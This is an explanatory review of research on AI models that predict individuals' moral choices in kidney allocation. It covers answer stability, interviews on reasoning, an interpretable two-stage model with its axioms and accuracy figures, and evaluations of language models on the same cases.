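If a person answers the same moral question differently on two occasions, an AI adviser could follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on why the person changed. Many participants used fewer features as the survey went on. The adviser should follow their earlier answers, from when they considered all the information, if they were tired and looking for shortcuts, but the later ones if they were working out what mattered to them.

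It is also unclear why some people kept using many features. They may not have made up their minds, in which case the adviser should ask more questions before it follows any of their answers. Or they may prefer to think through each case anew because the stakes are high. The adviser could then learn from their current answers and point out any contradictions among them.

Some technical methods for handling inconsistent answers give more weight to recent ones, while others treat the inconsistency as noise and try to limit its influence. Using the wrong method could do harm, since one that filters out noise might also filter out a sincere change of mind.

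This also complicates the idea of a moral GPS. Suppose a surgeon gives their usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time. An adviser that always predicted the usual answer would still disagree with the surgeon the other 14% of the time. Some of those disagreements would catch a tired surgeon's mistake, but in others the surgeon might have thought of something new, and the choices alone would not be enough to distinguish the two.

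Consistent answers don't prove that a model has captured what a person cares about. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted models among people with stable answers, who relied on few features but said that more of them mattered. Comparisons using participants' rankings and written explanations showed no clear difference between these people and the others. The researchers conclude that studies need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

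## How people reach their judgments, and models built to follow them

The team had already begun asking people for their reasons. The researchers interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024 for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation, named the facts about patients that should count, and then talked through three comparisons between two patients.

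The researchers built one comparison around two features the participant had just called relevant, one favoring each patient. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from the contested cases in the 2024 stability study. These divided people again, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

### Different routes to an answer

In the closer of the two cases, only patient A had a dependent, but A would gain 10 years of life and B would gain 20. One participant found the choice very difficult and picked B for the 20 years. Another thought that the pros and cons cancelled out, and chose A because A had waited longer. A third also chose A, imagining that the dependent was a child who would be a young adult in 10 years. A survey would have recorded the same answer from the last two people, although they had quite different reasons.

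Ten participants used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. For example, some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Two thought dependents mattered only if the dependents, or the patient, were young. Several ignored small differences between patients, such as two years in time on the waiting list. In hard cases, eight people settled on one decisive feature, while four gave each patient points and compared the totals.

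Four participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining their views. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their answer.

The researchers also showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, from going with their gut to adding up weights. Many said that adding up weights was closest to their own method, but they could only say which features mattered more, not how much more. The researchers did not find this part of the interview very useful, partly because participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

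Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 urged caution and human oversight. One liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" and not feeling guilty afterward, which is nearly the opposite of a moral GPS. Another was most afraid of losing empathy. All had signed up online and knew the study was about AI, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

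### Why a weighted sum fails

One participant considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. A model that adds a fixed weight *w* for each dependent can't represent this view, because the second dependent makes no difference only if *w* is zero, and then the first makes no difference either.

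As an example with invented numbers, suppose that having any dependents counts for 1 with this person, and each year of life gained counts for 0.1. Patient A has two dependents and would gain 10 years, while patient B has one and would gain 15. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these results:

| Rule for dependents | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number counts for 1 (the person's own rule) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 38% |
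| Each counts for 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 62% |
| Each counts for 0.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 50% |

With a weight of 1, the model predicts the wrong patient. Halving the weight reduces this error but creates another, because the model then undervalues a single dependent when the other patient has none.

### The two-stage model

Cousins and colleagues wanted a model that could learn such rules and still be readable. In their two-stage model, a learned editing rule first turns each feature into a score. For instance, it may ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or give less and less credit for each additional year of life. A fixed rule then adds up the scores and compares the two patients:

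P(A chosen over B) = σ([h₁(a₁) + … + h_d(a_d)] − [h₁(b₁) + … + h_d(b_d)])

Here a₁ is patient A's value on feature 1, h₁ is the editing rule for that feature, *d* is the number of features, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. If every editing rule only multiplies the value by a weight, and σ is the logistic curve, this is the Bradley-Terry model. An editing rule can also depend on another feature, for example so that dependents count for more if the patient is young.

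The researchers derived this form from a few axioms, which are simple conditions that they thought a good way of choosing should meet. H(A, B) stands for the probability of choosing A over B:

- Complementarity: the order of the patients doesn't matter, so H(A, B) = 1 − H(B, A).
- Weak transitivity: comparing A with B, and B with C, is enough to work out how A compares with C. In symbols, H(A, C) = f(H(A, B), H(B, C)) for some continuous function f.
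- Codomain span: for any patient A and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, some possible patient B gives H(A, B) = *p*.
- Noninteractive compositionality: suppose B differs from A in one feature, C differs from A in another, and D combines both changes. Then H(A, B) and H(A, C) are enough to work out H(A, D).

The first three conditions together imply that

H(A, C) = σ(σ⁻¹(H(A, B)) + σ⁻¹(H(B, C)))

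where σ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a difference between scores. With the logistic curve, if a person chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, they should choose A over C about 84% of the time. The last condition splits each patient's score into separate scores for the features. A weaker version of it allows exceptions for particular features, such as the patient's age.

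This derivation gives a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't prove that people's choices will fit it. Codomain span requires that every probability be possible, but a survey with four features and three values for each has only 81 possible patients, too few to produce them all. Cousins and colleagues also acknowledge that people violate some of the axioms, which describe an ideal. They leave open whether AI should follow the process people use or an idealized version of it.

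The formula also leaves out the habit of ignoring small differences, which came up in the interviews. If a two-year difference in waiting time never matters, then one year must get the same score as three, and three the same as five. One year and five years then get the same score too, so a four-year difference couldn't matter either.

### How well it predicts

The team tested the model on the answers from the 2024 stability study, without the repeated cases. This gave them 15 people from the first study, with about 383 answers each, and 40 from the second, with about 330. They also simulated five decision-makers who used rules like those from the interviews, with 1,000 comparisons each. They fitted each model to 70% of a person's answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. The average accuracy was:

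| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point better than a weighted sum. It was four points better with the simulated people, but the researchers had designed them to use thresholds and similar rules.

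The simulations are still useful because the true rule is known. One simulated person gave a point for having any dependents, one for waiting more than six years, and one to whichever patient would gain more years of life, with some random noise. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds, which were hard to see in the weighted sum or the decision tree.

For one real participant, the model was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the weighted sum. The model was also more detailed. It gave a first dependent much more weight than a second, and it gave weight to extra decades of life only if the patient had no dependents. This pattern is plausible, but Cousins and colleagues inferred it from the person's choices alone. They call for user studies to test whether people understand and trust such models.

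### General language models on the same cases

A hospital could ask a general language model instead of fitting a model to each person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in June 2025) tested nine such models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases from the Duke team's surveys. John Dickerson had worked on the team's kidney exchange and indecision studies, but this paper acknowledges funding only from the US National Science Foundation.

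The models' choices mostly matched people's when patients differed only in age or drinking. The models were less reliable when patients differed in how many dependents they had, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favored patients with fewer dependents. Reversing the order in which the patients were described changed Haiku's preference in 5 of 14 cases, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

When several features conflicted, some models put one feature above everything else. Both DeepSeek models ranked every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old, which people in the 2020 survey had not done. On the contested cases from the stability study, the models often went against the human majority. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

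The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. Across 14 cases, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while the figure for individual models ranged from 0.2% to 6%. A person who answers the same case repeatedly is also fairly consistent, so this uniformity is not necessarily a fault. It becomes a problem if a hospital treats one model's answer as the view of the public, because a single answer doesn't show how much people disagree.

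The models rarely chose a coin flip when the researchers offered one, unlike the people in the team's indecision experiment. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, helped considerably. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. The accuracy of the best, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% when it had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also flip a coin. A small neural network and a decision tree trained only on the survey did about as well. The fine-tuned models had learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

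Language models did much worse when they were only shown some of a person's answers, without further training. After seeing 20 answers, the best language model predicted the person's other 20 with 64% accuracy. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers reached 82%. For predicting one person's answers in a narrow survey like this one, general knowledge of ethics seems to help less than fitting a model to that person.

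Newer models behaved differently in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), which tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In its kidney cases, patient A has no harmful habits, while patient B used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. The options were to choose A, choose B or decide randomly. In an earlier study by the Duke team, 68% of people chose A. The models usually decided randomly, choosing A 9% of the time with extended reasoning and 25% without it.

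The models rated patients' responsibility for such habits at 4.43 on average on a five-point scale, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. Their judgments were also more forgiving than people's if B had no way of knowing the risks.

This doesn't show that newer models have become more indecisive, since a model that chooses a lottery because it considers a lottery fair has still made a decision. Hosseini and colleagues got similar results when they called the random option a coin flip, and they attribute the contrast with the 2025 findings to the cases, in which the patients differed only in a past habit. Both the models and the cases had changed between the two studies, so comparing the results can't fully separate the causes.

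### Matching reasons or only answers

Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for uses like online recommendations, but they argue that kidney allocation is different because there is no agreed right answer to check a model against, so its users have to judge how it decides. They also cite research on bail decisions in which people expected as much justification from AI as from a human. One of the team's interviewees similarly worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process."

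The accuracy figures give some support to the opposite view, since a weighted sum predicted real people almost as well as the two-stage model and is easy to interpret. Moreover, the reasons people give may not be the ones that influenced them, and a model that copied a mistaken explanation would be no improvement. The interviewers could not detect considerations that participants didn't mention, and in the team's 2025 survey, people's ratings of what had influenced them did not always match their choices.

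Neural networks and random forests predicted the real participants' judgments slightly less accurately than the two readable models did. The usual reason to ignore how people think, that opaque models predict better, therefore didn't apply here. A hospital would give up little or no accuracy by choosing a model that its staff can inspect.

Two models can also make the same predictions on a survey but different ones for cases outside it. The patients in the 2024 study had at most two dependents. For a patient with five, a weighted sum would count the fifth dependent as much as the first, while a person who only cares whether a patient has any dependents would give the fifth no extra weight. The two-stage model has no score for five dependents, but its users could see that it had learned a threshold and extend that rule to five.

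A model can match one step of people's reasoning and still differ from them in its final choice, so researchers need to test both the reasons and the choice. Hosseini and colleagues warn that when a model's output matches a doctor's view that a patient is responsible for an illness, the doctor may expect the model's recommendation to reflect that view, even though the model would recommend a lottery.

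How much the reasons matter also depends on the use. They matter little when scores only break ties, as in the team's kidney exchange algorithm. They matter more for a moral GPS, which is most useful when it disagrees with its user, because the user then needs to know why. For example, a surgeon might consider whether patients have dependents but not how many. If the surgeon can see that the moral GPS favored a patient for having a second child, the surgeon can correct that rule. With only a prediction, the surgeon would have to guess whether the disagreement came from the surgeon's mistake or the model's.
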